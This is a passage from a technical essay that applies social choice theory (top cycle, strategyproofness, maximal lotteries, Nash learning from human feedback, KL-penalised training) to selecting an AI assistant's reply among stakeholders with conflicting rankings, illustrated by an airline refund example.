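It also violates γ (expansion consistency), although the top cycle and the Pareto rule each satisfy γ. Suppose the stakeholders rank six new responses, where g′ is a flawed copy of g and h′ is a flawed copy of h.

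| Stakeholder | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (developer) | k, g, x, g′, h, h′ |
| 2 (airline) | g, g′, h, x, h′, k |
| 3 (passenger) | h, h′, k, x, g, g′ |

The responses arrive in two batches that share x. In {x, h′, k, g}, x beats h′, h′ beats k, k beats g, and g beats x. In {x, g′, h}, x beats g′, g′ beats h, and h beats x. Each of these votes is 2–1, so the filter deletes nothing and the rule selects every response in both batches.

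The merged menu contains each flawed copy alongside its original. Everyone prefers g to g′ and h to h′, so the filter deletes both copies. x could beat only those copies. It loses to g, h and k, which form their own cycle, and the rule selects those three. The rule therefore selects x from each batch but not from the merged menu.

The filtered rule keeps the protection against spoilers that makes expansion consistency attractive. Under this condition, which Holliday and colleagues call binary γ, a rule that selects x from a menu, and selects only x from {x, y}, must still select x after y joins the menu. Suppose x beats a newcomer y. If another response dominates y, the filter deletes y and the result stays the same. If nothing dominates y, the filter may delete responses that y dominates, including some through which x reaches the others. But y beats or ties with everything that those responses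 beat or tie with, so x can reach the others through y instead. Only a newcomer that beats x can displace it, as h does in the example.

The designer can keep γ in full by reversing the two steps, computing the top cycle first and then deleting dominated responses. This selects the responses in the top cycle that the Pareto rule also selects. There is always at least one, because any response that dominates a member of the top cycle also beats it and so is in the top cycle too. If both rules select a response from two menus, both also select it from the combined menu, so the reversed rule satisfies γ. In the example it selects g, h, k and x. But Brandt and Lederer report that people can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences under the reversed rule, though not under the filtered top cycle.

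### Gaining from a false ranking

A rule works with the rankings that stakeholders report, and a company might report a false ranking if that brought it a better result. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by reporting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that always select a single option and under which any of three or more options can win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if one person dictates the result. The theorem does not cover rules that allow ties. To judge whether one of those is strategyproof, one must first decide when a person prefers one set of tied responses to another.

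Brandt and Lederer use a definition that goes back to the work of Peter Fishburn. A stakeholder prefers set X to a different set Y if two conditions hold:

- they rank everything that is in X but not in Y above everything in Y;
- they rank everything in X above everything that is in Y but not in X.

For example, a person prefers the changed set if a response they like better than all the current members is added, or if the one they like least is removed. Many other pairs of sets cannot be compared under this definition, so a change from one to the other doesn't count as a gain.

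The uncovered set fails this test once the menu has five responses. Suppose three stakeholders rank five responses as follows.

| Stakeholder | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | y, x, v, z, w |
| 2 | z, w, x, y, v |
| 3 | v, w, x, y, z |

The uncovered set selects v, w and x. It leaves out y because x beats y and also beats v and z, the only responses that y beats. If stakeholder 1 falsely reports v above x, then v beats x by two votes to one, and x no longer covers y. The uncovered set then selects v, w, x and y, so the lie adds stakeholder 1's favourite response, y, without removing any others. The lie would not change the top cycle, which contains all five responses under both reports.

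The top cycle is strategyproof on every menu. Suppose a stakeholder's false report changes the top cycle from Y to a set X that the stakeholder prefers. If X lies inside Y, the stakeholder truly prefers everything in X to the rest of Y, so the false report cannot have helped X against those responses. X must therefore have beaten them before the false report, which contradicts Y being the smallest dominant set. If X contains responses outside Y, the stakeholder truly prefers these new responses to everything in Y, so the false report cannot have helped them against Y, and they still lose to all of Y. Since everything in X now beats everything outside it, all of Y must belong to X. Y then beats the new responses as well as everything outside X, which contradicts X being the smallest dominant set after the false report.

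### Which rules are strategyproof

Brandt and Lederer prove that very few other rules share this property. Their theorem covers rules that depend only on majority margins, treat all responses alike, give the same result when every voter is copied the same number of times, and can select any given response alone under suitable rankings. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it always selects a dominant set and is robust. A rule is robust if, whenever the set it selects under one collection of rankings is also dominant under a second collection, it selects nothing outside that set under the second.

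The top cycle is the only strategyproof rule that depends solely on the margins between pairs of responses, gives the same result when every stakeholder is copied the same number of times, and can select any given set of responses under some rankings.

In the refund case the only dominant set is the full menu, so any strategyproof rule covered by the general theorem must select d. This argument uses no consistency condition. It also shows that stakeholders can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking under Split Cycle, which meets the theorem's other conditions but excludes d. There is one exception: if majority ties never occur and there are at most four responses, the uncovered set is also strategyproof.

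The theorem does not cover the filtered top cycle because margins alone do not show which responses are dominated. Brandt and Lederer state that the filtered rule is strategyproof and meets all their conditions except dependence on margins alone. The extra information is easy to get in a deployed assistant. If the number of stakeholders is fixed and known, a response is dominated exactly when it loses to another by a margin equal to that number. Brandt and Lederer acknowledge that their theorems need groups of varying size, because with a fixed group the Pareto rule also meets all the conditions.

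Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, proved that no rule based only on which response wins each pair can both satisfy the Pareto condition and be strategyproof in Fishburn's sense. Knowing the number of stakeholders as well does not remove this conflict. The theorem cannot apply to menus of four or fewer responses without ties, because the uncovered set meets both conditions there. With five responses there are about 10¹⁸ possible rules, too many to test one by one, so Brandt and Geist translated the conditions into logical formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. They then extracted a proof that people can check by hand.

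The filtered rule also depends on strict rankings to be strategyproof. *The Incompatibility of Fishburn-Strategyproofness and Pareto-Efficiency* (Brandt, Eberl and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that, with at least three people and three options, no rule can treat everyone alike, exclude dominated options and be strategyproof if people may be indifferent between options. This matters for AI responses because stakeholders are likely to be indifferent between two paraphrases of the same answer.

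### How much protection strategyproofness gives

Fishburn's definition, like Fishburn-efficiency, suits voters who know that a lottery or a chairperson will break the tie but don't know the odds or the chairperson's ranking. Brandt and Geist also discuss Jerry Kelly's more cautious definition, for voters who know nothing about how ties are broken. Under it, a voter prefers one set to another only if everything in the first is at least as good as everything in the second. The uncovered set is strategyproof in this weaker sense. Stakeholder 1's lie no longer counts as gaining them anything, because both selections include w, their last choice.

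A published tie-breaking method can give stakeholders a good reason to misreport their rankings. In the refund case, suppose the assistant picks at random, with equal odds, from the top cycle's four responses. If the developer falsely reports b above a, then b beats every other response and wins. The developer gets its second choice for certain instead of a one-in-four chance of each response. If it values the four places at 3, 2, 1 and 0, its expected value rises from 1.5 to 2. The top cycle is still strategyproof in Fishburn's sense, because the developer does not prefer b to everything else in the larger selection.

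The rule that best resists lying under Fishburn's definition can still reward it in practice, so the loss of strategyproofness is less serious than the theorems imply. The Pareto rule avoids the conflict altogether because it is also strategyproof in Fishburn's sense when rankings are strict, but it leaves nearly every disagreement unresolved.

### Why γ leaves ties

The assistant can send only one reply, so a long list of tied responses is a drawback. Some ties are unavoidable if a rule treats stakeholders and responses equally. If two people disagree about two responses, for example, the rule has no fair reason to select one over the other. Holliday and colleagues' first theorem therefore uses a weaker condition than always selecting a single winner. Under this condition, which they call α-resoluteness, if a rule selects x from a menu and only x from {x, y}, then adding y to the menu must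 not increase the number of responses selected.

No rule can meet all the following conditions on menus of up to six candidates:

- it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike;
- it selects one winner from any pair that is not exactly tied;
- it satisfies binary γ;
- it satisfies α-resoluteness.

Six is the exact threshold, because some rule meets all of them on menus of up to five.

If we require γ instead of binary γ, a conflict arises in the refund case when there are five responses. Suppose the airline adds response e, an offer of a travel voucher.

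| Stakeholder | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (developer) | a, b, c, e, d |
| 2 (airline) | e, b, c, d, a |
| 3 (passenger) | c, d, a, e, b |

Any symmetric rule that satisfies γ and follows the majority on pairs selects all of {a, b, c}. When d is added, γ requires the rule to keep all three, as the previous section showed. If the rule also selects d, the selection grows from three to four even though d loses to c, which already violates α-resoluteness.

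If the rule leaves d out, the problem appears when e arrives. The voucher also loses to c, by two votes to one. But {b, c, e} and {a, d, e} are both Condorcet cycles, so the rule selects every response in each, and γ requires it to select e from their union, which is the full menu. The same reasoning keeps the other three:

- The rule selects a from {a, b, c} and {a, d, e}.
- It selects b from {a, b, d} and {b, c, e}.
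- It selects c from {a, b, c}, {b, c, e} and {c, d}.

The selection again grows from three responses to four. This happens under both the uncovered set and Split Cycle, so adding a voucher that most stakeholders like less than the refund form leaves the assistant with one more tied response.

The problem also arises in less symmetric cases than this example. Holliday and colleagues' second theorem requires a single winner only when no two pairs of candidates have the same margin, as usually happens in large electorates. No rule can satisfy this requirement together with binary γ and equal treatment of voters and candidates on menus of up to four candidates. On menus of up to three, Split Cycle and several other rules satisfy all these conditions.

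An example with four responses and six different margins shows how the tie arises. Suppose p beats q by 2, r beats p by 4, q beats r by 6, p beats s by 8, s beats r by 10, and q beats s by 12. A natural way to settle a cycle of three is to ignore its weakest win. On {p, r, s}, that is r's win over p, so p is selected. Since p beats q, binary γ requires the rule to keep selecting p when q is added. On {p, q, r}, the weakest win is p's over q, so q is selected. Since q beats s, the rule must also keep selecting q when s is added. It therefore selects both p and q from the full menu. The theorem shows that no other way of settling the smaller menus always avoids such ties.

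This second theorem matters for large annotator pools but hardly at all for three stakeholders. With strict rankings, three people can produce only margins of 1 and 3, while six different margins require at least 11 people. An assistant with three stakeholders will therefore repeatedly face the more symmetric cases, where equal treatment often forces a tie under any rule.

These results apply equally to rules that select dominated responses, and the top cycle leaves more ties than the uncovered set. They therefore reflect a drawback of expansion consistency. The Pareto condition slightly reduces this drawback by removing responses from the tie.

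### A priority order among responses

Horan and Sprumont (2022), in *Two-stage majoritarian choice*, keep γ and always select a single response by giving up the equal treatment of responses. Their rule first removes every response that loses by majority to one with higher priority in a fixed order. It then selects the remaining response that beats all the others that remain. This is always the one with the lowest priority, because any response that lost to a higher-priority one has already been removed. The rule assumes that no majority vote is tied.

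This rule can select a dominated response. With the priority order d, a, b, c in the refund case, the first stage removes a because it loses to d, b because it loses to a, and c because it loses to b, so only d remains. With the order a, d, b, c, the first stage removes b and c but leaves a and d, and d beats a in the second stage. The two orders must give the same result because Horan and Sprumont prove that swapping the top two places never changes it.

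Response d loses under the other 22 orders, with b winning under ten, c under eight and a under four. But any dominated response in the top cycle can be selected, because every response in the top cycle wins under some priority order. Horan and Sprumont conclude that all their rules sometimes select dominated options. They illustrate this with an example they attribute to Bordes (1979), which has the same rankings as the refund case under different labels.

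A suitable priority order removes the problem. For public policies, Horan and Sprumont suggest giving priority to cheaper or fairer options. For committees, they suggest using the chairperson's own ranking, which also guarantees the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers c to d, the chairperson does too, so c has higher priority than d and beats it, and the first stage removes d. The resulting rule follows the majority on pairs, satisfies γ, excludes dominated responses and always selects one reply.

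Excluding dominated responses this way gives one stakeholder a special role. In the refund case, the stakeholder whose ranking sets the priority order gets their favourite response. This is much less power than a dictator has, because any response that beats all the others by majority still wins. An airline or a regulator might accept this arrangement if that stakeholder's role were public. Holliday and colleagues note that their first impossibility result no longer holds if a rule may favour either one voter or some candidates, and they show this with a rule of the same form.

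### Comparing responses one after another

A simpler way to get a single reply is successive comparison, which keeps one response at a time and replaces it whenever a majority prefers the next. It gives the passenger d when the responses arrive in the order c, b, a, d. The first of five paradoxes listed in Fishburn's *Paradoxes of voting* (1974) is that a series of majority votes can elect an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative.

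Response d wins in only two of the 24 possible orders, those where it comes last and a comes just before it, so its chance of winning under a random order is one in twelve. As Horan and Sprumont report, Nicholas Miller showed in 1977 that every response in the top cycle wins under some order and no other response ever wins.

Successive comparison risks selecting d without the usual benefit, because it does not satisfy γ. If a, b and c are compared in that order, a beats b, c beats a, and the passenger gets the refund form. If d comes before them, d beats a, b beats d, and b then beats c, so the passenger gets the rebooking offer instead. The form with the missing step, d, loses but changes the winner by eliminating a, the only response that beats b.

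### Do AI systems select responses this way?

Many AI systems generate several responses and return only the best one, a method called best-of-n selection. Some evidence suggests that comparing responses directly finds the best one more reliably than scoring each separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Selecting by the judge's scores captured only 21% of the improvement of perfect selection over random choice. In another test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the figure from 21.1% to 61.2%.

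*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same successive procedure. The responses are shuffled, the first two are compared, and the best so far is then compared with each remaining response in turn. But a single preference model makes every comparison. If its judgements form a consistent ranking, the procedure selects the model's top-ranked response in any order. The problem can recur if the model has learned what most people prefer on each pair. In the refund case, an accurate model of those preferences would reproduce the majority cycle, and the procedure could return d.

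Knockout tournaments are another method. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), a language model scores responses in consecutive pairs, the winners advance, and a response without an opponent advances automatically. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) is closer to a vote among stakeholders. Several verifiers, each judging a different aspect, vote on every match, and the response with more votes advances.

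If the three stakeholders voted in a knockout of four, d could not win, because it would have to win two matches and it beats only a. It can win a larger knockout. Suppose four more responses enter that everyone ranks below the original four. If b meets c in the first round, a meets one of the poor responses, and d is in the other half of the draw, then b knocks out c, a knocks out b, and d beats a in the final. In a random draw, this happens with probability 4/105, or about one in 26. Under successive comparison in random order, the poor responses make no difference, and d's chance of winning remains one in twelve.

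With automatic advancement, d can win even when there are only five responses. If the order is c, b, a, then a poor response, then d, d has no opponent in the first two rounds. By the time it plays, b has eliminated c and a has eliminated b, so d only needs to beat a.

Either method can avoid returning a dominated response. After finding a winner, the system can compare it with every other response and switch whenever all the stakeholders prefer the alternative. If each stakeholder's judgements form a consistent ranking, any response that dominates the new winner also dominates the old one. Responses already checked therefore don't need checking again, and one pass through the list is enough. In the refund case, the check replaces d with c. A knockout or successive comparison of 100 responses takes 99 comparisons, and the check adds at most 99 more, whereas comparing every pair would take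 4,950.

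## Choosing among responses by lottery

An assistant that faces a tie must still send one reply. The designer can have it choose among the tied responses with equal probability, or let the stakeholders' rankings determine the probabilities. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) introduced maximal lotteries. In the refund case, the maximal lottery gives a, b and c a probability of one third each and d a probability of zero.

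### A game for majority margins

In a two-player game, each player picks a response without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 receives the majority margin of their response over player 2's, and player 2 loses the same amount. The table shows player 1's payoffs in the refund case, with a lottery in the last row.

| Player 1 picks | against a | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
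| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| d | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| a, b or c, one third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every response here loses to some other, so an opponent who notices that a player always picks the same one can beat it. The player can avoid this by randomising with the lottery in the last row. Its expected payoff against any single response is never negative, and its payoff against a mixture is an average of those in the row, so no opponent can expect to beat it. If both players use this lottery, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium distributions of this game are exactly the maximal lotteries. At least one always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, and linear programming finds one efficiently.

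An equal lottery over all four responses fails this test because its average payoff against c is (−1 + 1 + 0 − 3)/4, or −3/4.

### Why a dominated response gets no probability

Suppose that all n stakeholders prefer x to y. As the proof for the uncovered set showed, x then has at least as large a margin as y against any third response. Response x has a margin of 0 against itself and n against y, while y has a margin of −n against x and 0 against itself. So x does at least as well as y against every response, and strictly better against x and y.

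Suppose a lottery p gives y some positive probability, and let q be p with this probability moved to x. Any lottery has an expected margin of zero against itself, so q's margin over p comes entirely from the change. This margin is at least n · p(y) · (p(x) + p(y)), which is positive. Since q beats p, p cannot be a maximal lottery.

If a lottery gives each of the four responses an equal chance, moving d's 1/4 probability to c produces a lottery that beats the original by 3 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

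This proof also shows that the refund case has only one maximal lottery. With d excluded, a lottery avoids losing to a only if it gives c at least as much probability as b. It avoids losing to b only if it gives a at least as much as c, and it avoids losing to c only if it gives b at least as much as a. The three probabilities must therefore be equal.

Majority ties do not affect the proof. For example, when only the developer and the airline choose from {a, c, d}, every mixture of a and c is a maximal lottery, and no maximal lottery includes d. The proof also works when some stakeholders are indifferent between x and y, as long as at least one prefers x and nobody prefers y.

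### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already assigns probabilities to its possible replies, so training can push those probabilities towards a maximal lottery. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a method for doing this called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Developers first train a preference model to predict the share of people who would prefer one reply to another. They then train the language model against an opposing policy, or distribution over replies, to find the policy that gets the largest share of preferences against its strongest opponent.

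If a share t of n stakeholders prefers x to y, the margin is n(2t − 1). Using shares instead of margins only shifts and rescales the payoffs, so the equilibria are the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that NLHF without an added penalty leads to a maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people each count as half a vote for each reply. Ordinary comparison data meets this condition if indifferent annotators choose at random.

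*Jackpot!* also tests the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, by training it on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favourite colour. When three simulated people had cyclic preferences over red, green and blue, self-play training led the model to name each colour about a third of the time. A copy trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model always named the same colour.

In another population, two people ranked red first, green second and blue third, while three ranked blue first, red second and green third. The self-play model named blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. Everyone in this population prefers red to green, so green is dominated, but blue beats both by majority, so the lottery always picks blue. None of the experiments combines a majority cycle with a dominated option, which is the case where the top cycle can include the dominated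 option. The experiments also use single-word responses, so training can explore every option.

### Consistency for lotteries and for responses

One choice function selects every response that has positive probability in some maximal lottery. It excludes dominated responses but satisfies neither α (contraction consistency) nor γ (expansion consistency).

α has to fail, since Condorcet's cycle rules it out for any rule that follows the majority on pairs. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) works out the probabilities in such a cycle: b has no chance on {a, b}, but gets one third once c joins the menu.

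The menu with the travel voucher, e, shows that γ fails too. On each of the cycles {b, c, e} and {a, d, e}, e has probability 1/3. But on the full menu, an equal lottery over a, b and c has an expected margin of 1/3 against e and 1 against d. This is the only maximal lottery, and it gives e probability zero.

This violation is an advantage for the assistant, because adding the voucher creates a fourth tied response under the uncovered set and Split Cycle but does not change the maximal lottery.

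A rule can again be consistent if each menu contains all lotteries over its responses and the rule selects among those lotteries. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, define contraction and expansion for convex menus, which contain every mixture of their members. Contraction is the same as before. Expansion requires that if a lottery is selected from each of two menus, it is also selected from the menu that contains the members of both and all mixtures of them.

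Maximal lotteries satisfy both α and γ. They satisfy α because a lottery that is unbeaten on a large menu is also unbeaten on any smaller menu that contains it. They satisfy γ because if nothing on either of two menus beats a lottery, no mixture of their members does either, since the lottery's margin over a mixture is the average of its margins over the parts. In the voucher example, the equal lottery over a, b and c is maximal on {a, b, c, d} and on {a, b, c, e}, and it is also maximal on the merged menu {a, b, c, d, e}.

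Condorcet's cycle no longer conflicts with α because the rule selects a mixture of a, b and c from the full menu. That mixture is not available on any menu limited to two of them, so α does not restrict what the rule selects from those menus. The conflict disappears partly because α is less restrictive here. A passenger who receives b from the lottery over {a, b, c} can still complain that b would have had no chance against a alone.

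Brandl and Brandt also prove a version of Sen's theorem for these menus. A choice function satisfies both conditions exactly when it selects the best lotteries according to a fixed preference relation that is continuous and convex. Continuity means that slight changes in probabilities do not suddenly reverse a preference, and convexity means that mixing lotteries preserves it. The relation may contain cycles, because continuity and convexity guarantee that every closed convex menu has a best lottery.

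They note that stronger expansion conditions do not generally hold, and the refund case shows why β+ (strong expansion consistency) does not. The maximal lottery ties with a, so the rule selects everything from the menu of mixtures of the two, including a for certain. Since the rule selects the maximal lottery from the full menu, β+ would require it to select a for certain from that menu too. From the menu of mixtures of a and d, the rule selects only d, so β+ would then require it to select d from the full menu. Randomising thus removes the conflict between α and majority rule but leaves β+ in conflict with the Pareto condition.

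### Arrow's conditions without a dictator

Brandl and Brandt's main result concerns collective preferences over lotteries. They keep Arrow's two best-known conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as q, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers p, the group does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's preferences among lotteries over a set of responses depend only on individual preferences among those same lotteries.

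Arrow also required the collective preference to be transitive. Brandl and Brandt replace transitivity with continuity, convexity and a technical symmetry condition, and also require the rule to treat everyone alike. They ask which individual preferences make such a rule possible. They assume a broad range of admissible preferences, so people may, for instance, rank the responses in any order.

With at least four responses in the wider universe, the conditions can hold together only if everyone compares lotteries in one particular way. A person must prefer p to q exactly when a response drawn from p is more likely to be better than one drawn from q than the reverse. With at least five, just one collective preference meets the conditions, and it compares lotteries by expected majority margin. The best lotteries under it are the maximal lotteries. (The menu at hand may be shorter, since these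 minimums apply to all the responses the rule might ever face.)

In one of their examples, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The best mixture is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. In a cycle of three, each proposal's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C has the largest share because A's margin over B is the largest. Withdrawing the fourth proposal, which has no share, doesn't change the mixture.

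The restriction on preferences is severe because it does not account for how much someone prefers one response to another. In the refund case, the developer ranks the responses a, b, c, d from best to worst. It would have to be indifferent between c for certain and a coin toss between a and d, even if sending d exposed it to a lawsuit. It would also have to prefer a lottery that gives a with probability two thirds and c with probability one third to b for certain, however small the difference between a and b.

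Such preferences can be cyclic even for one person with a consistent ranking. For example, the developer would have to prefer c for certain to a lottery with a 2/5 chance of a and a 3/5 chance of d, that lottery to one with a 3/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of d, and the second lottery to c. Brandl and Brandt cite an experimental study by Butler and Pogrebna (2018) that found significant evidence of people choosing in this way. The assumption therefore has some empirical support, though it does not describe an airline that calculates expected costs.

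Brandl and Brandt show that if people maximise expected utility instead, treating everyone alike is compatible with Arrow's conditions only when each person sorts the responses into two classes, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, which counts how many people consider each response good.

A maximal lottery never includes a dominated response such as d, whatever the stakeholders think about risk, because the proof uses only their rankings. The restriction matters for the stronger claim that there is no other lottery that everyone prefers.

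### Smith consistency is not the Pareto condition

Research on NLHF usually tests for Smith consistency instead. A training method is Smith consistent if it gives probability only to responses in the Smith set, another name for the top cycle. In the refund case, the top cycle is the whole menu, so every policy meets this standard, including the uniform policy, which sends the defective form a quarter of the time, and a policy that always sends d.

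The Pareto condition does not imply Smith consistency either. Suppose the assistant picks a stakeholder at random and sends that person's favourite response. It never sends a dominated response. But when only a, c and d are available, it sends response a with probability 1/3, even though c beats both a and d and is the only member of the top cycle.

Shi and colleagues ask how far developers can change the payoffs in NLHF without losing Smith consistency. If a share t of people prefers one reply to another, the player who picked it receives Ψ(t) instead of t. The theorem assumes that no two replies tie and that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. Under these assumptions, the method is Smith consistent exactly when:

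- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t from 0 to 1; and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t is below 1/2.

Once Ψ(1/2) is subtracted from every payoff, the conditions require the winner to gain exactly what the loser loses and every majority win to have a positive payoff. These conditions are enough to keep every equilibrium policy inside the top cycle. Suppose a policy gives some probability to replies outside the top cycle. If it also gives some probability to replies inside, a player can move all the probability to those replies, keeping their relative proportions. The new policy breaks even against the part of the old one inside the top cycle and wins against the rest, so the old policy was not an equilibrium. If the old policy gave the top cycle no probability, any reply in the top cycle would beat it, so it was not an equilibrium in this case either.

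Shi and colleagues prove the converse with menus of four and six replies built from majority cycles. They point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee that the predicted shares for the two sides add up to one. Training with such a model may not be Smith consistent.

The two conditions do not require Ψ to increase with t, but the proof that excludes dominated responses still works if Ψ never decreases. When everyone prefers x to y, the share that prefers x to any third response z is at least the share that prefers y to z, so x's payoff against z is at least y's. Against x and y themselves, x still does strictly better than y, because a unanimous win has a positive payoff. One Smith-consistent payoff that Shi and colleagues mention, the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)), is infinite when everyone agrees, so a developer would need to cap it for dominated responses.

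If the payoff sometimes decreases as the majority grows, the lottery can again include a response that everyone ranks below another. Suppose the refund case gains a second passenger, who shares the first's ranking (c, d, a, b), and a travel agent, who ranks the responses b, c, a, d. All five stakeholders prefer c to d. Let a winner receive 3 for a vote of 3–2 but only 1 for a larger majority, and let the loser lose the same amount.

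| Result | Votes | Winner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 3–2 | 3 |
| b beats c | 3–2 | 3 |
| b beats d | 3–2 | 3 |
| d beats a | 3–2 | 3 |
| c beats a | 4–1 | 1 |
| c beats d | 5–0 | 1 |

These payoffs fit a function that rises from 0 at t = 1/2 to 3 at 3/5, falls to 1 at 4/5 and then stays there, with matching negative values below 1/2. The function meets both of the theorem's conditions, but the equilibrium lottery gives a, b and d probability 1/3 each. This lottery has an expected payoff of 0 against each of a, b and d, and of (−1 + 3 − 1)/3 = 1/3 against c. Response c therefore has probability zero, while d, which everyone ranks below c, has probability 1/3. With ordinary majority margins, the probabilities would be 1/5 for a, 3/5 for b, 1/5 for c and zero for d.

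No developer would choose such payoffs deliberately, but Shi and colleagues also use Ψ to represent a learned preference model's errors. A model could produce these payoffs by exaggerating narrow majorities and underestimating large ones. It would predict the winner of every pair correctly and keep Smith consistency, but still lead to d. To exclude dominated responses, the model must also get the relative sizes of majorities roughly right.

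### The penalty for departing from a reference model

In practice, developers rarely train a model towards a pure maximal lottery. They start from a reference model that already writes fluent text and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference model's. Halpern and colleagues give the resulting objective, in which each player's score falls by τ times their own policy's divergence from the reference model. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

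π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Here π(y) is the probability of reply y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and P(y ≻ π) is the chance that a random stakeholder prefers y to a reply drawn from π, counting a reply compared with itself as 1/2. The exponential is never zero, so every reply the reference model can produce keeps some probability, even if it is dominated.

In the refund case, everyone ranks d directly below c, so the two forms do equally well against a and b. Their relative probabilities then follow a simple formula:

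π(d)/π(c) = π_ref(d)/π_ref(c) · exp(−(π(c) + π(d))/(2τ)).

The next table gives the equilibrium when the reference model produces all four responses equally often.

| Penalty weight τ | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 34% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 35% | 33% | 5% |
| 1 | 24% | 26% | 28% | 22% |

A light penalty does little harm on this short menu. But under the formula, the pressure against d depends on the combined probability that the policy produces c or d, which may be small when there are thousands of possible replies. If it is 1% and τ is 0.1, training reduces the ratio of d to c by only about 5%. A unanimous preference between two close variants therefore has almost no effect unless the model often produces one of them.

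How often the reference model produces each form also matters. Suppose it produces d ten times as often as c, τ is 0.1, and the trained policy produces the two forms 40% of the time in total. The trained policy still produces d about 1.35 times as often as c.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* calls a lottery ε-maximal if its chance of being preferred to any other lottery is at least 1/2 − ε. For the penalised equilibrium, ε is at most τ times the natural logarithm of 1/r, where r is the smallest probability the reference model gives any response. No policy's divergence from the reference model can exceed that logarithm, so the penalty cannot distort a comparison by more than τ times that amount. With four equally likely responses and τ = 0.1, ε is at most 0.14. The bound is much weaker for real text. If one possible response has 100 tokens (the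 short pieces of text a model generates one at a time), each with a reference probability of one half, the logarithm is at least 69. The bound then guarantees nothing unless τ is below about 0.007.

Some guarantees still hold under the penalty. The equilibrium formula implies that if everyone prefers x to y, training always lowers the ratio of y to x from its level in the reference model, because x always has the higher value of P. The trained policy can still send y more often than x.

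If the reference model treats replies x and y equally, the trained policy must send y less often than x, which satisfies the weak Pareto condition in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. That paper proposes a different training method that meets this condition by design, with an adjustment that shifts the policy towards the Condorcet winner.

Halpern and colleagues describe a guarantee about average welfare instead. NLHF keeps its optimal worst-case welfare ratio for any reference model and any strength of penalty, but only compared with policies that stay at least as close to the reference model as its own policy does. A policy can score well on this measure and still give some probability to a reply when everyone prefers another.

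A different penalty can avoid this problem. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to choose among AI systems rather than replies, with an optional penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities. In the refund case, with margins divided by the number of stakeholders, any λ up to 1 leaves the maximal lottery unchanged and d's probability at zero. Unlike the KL penalty, this one does not become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so a response's probability can reach zero. But it pulls the policy towards equal probabilities rather than towards a reference model, which makes sense for a short list of systems but not for text, where most possible strings are nonsense. The paper also allows a charge for each system's running costs, which could give d a positive probability again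 if c cost enough more than d.

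## Scoring responses with a single reward

Most developers who train a model on human judgements give each response a single number, called its reward, and favour the response with the highest reward, rather than using a vote or a lottery. If the rewards stay fixed when the set of available responses changes, this method satisfies both α (contraction consistency) and β+ (strong expansion consistency). If each reward is also a weighted sum of the stakeholders' own scores, with every weight positive, the method satisfies the Pareto condition too. No rule that follows the majority when choosing between two responses can meet all three conditions.

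### Adding up the stakeholders' scores

Suppose each stakeholder scores every response, giving higher scores to those they like better. The rule multiplies each stakeholder's scores by a positive weight, adds up the weighted scores for each response and selects the response with the highest total.

A response with the highest total on a menu also has the highest total on any smaller menu that contains it, so α holds. β+ holds because if a response with the highest total on the large menu also belongs to a smaller menu inside it, both menus have the same highest total, and everything the rule selects from the smaller menu is also selected from the larger one. The Pareto condition holds because if everyone prefers c to d, every stakeholder's score adds more to c's total than to d's.

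The points from Borda's rule are one possible set of scores.

| Response | Developer | Airline | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These scores can conflict with majority preference between two responses. If only b and c are available, c has the higher score, although the developer and the airline both prefer b. The scores also rank b above a and a above d, against majorities of two to one. Any rule that satisfies β+ and excludes d must overrule at least one of these three majorities, and equal weights overrule all of them. Unequal weights can reduce this to one, but only by favouring a stakeholder. If one stakeholder's weight is more than three times that of each of the others, the totals reproduce that stakeholder's ranking.

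### Where the scores come from

Rankings do not determine the scores. Tripling all the developer's scores leaves its ranking unchanged but makes response a the winner, so using the rule requires a reason to treat one point from the developer as equal to one point from the passenger. Economists call this interpersonal comparability.

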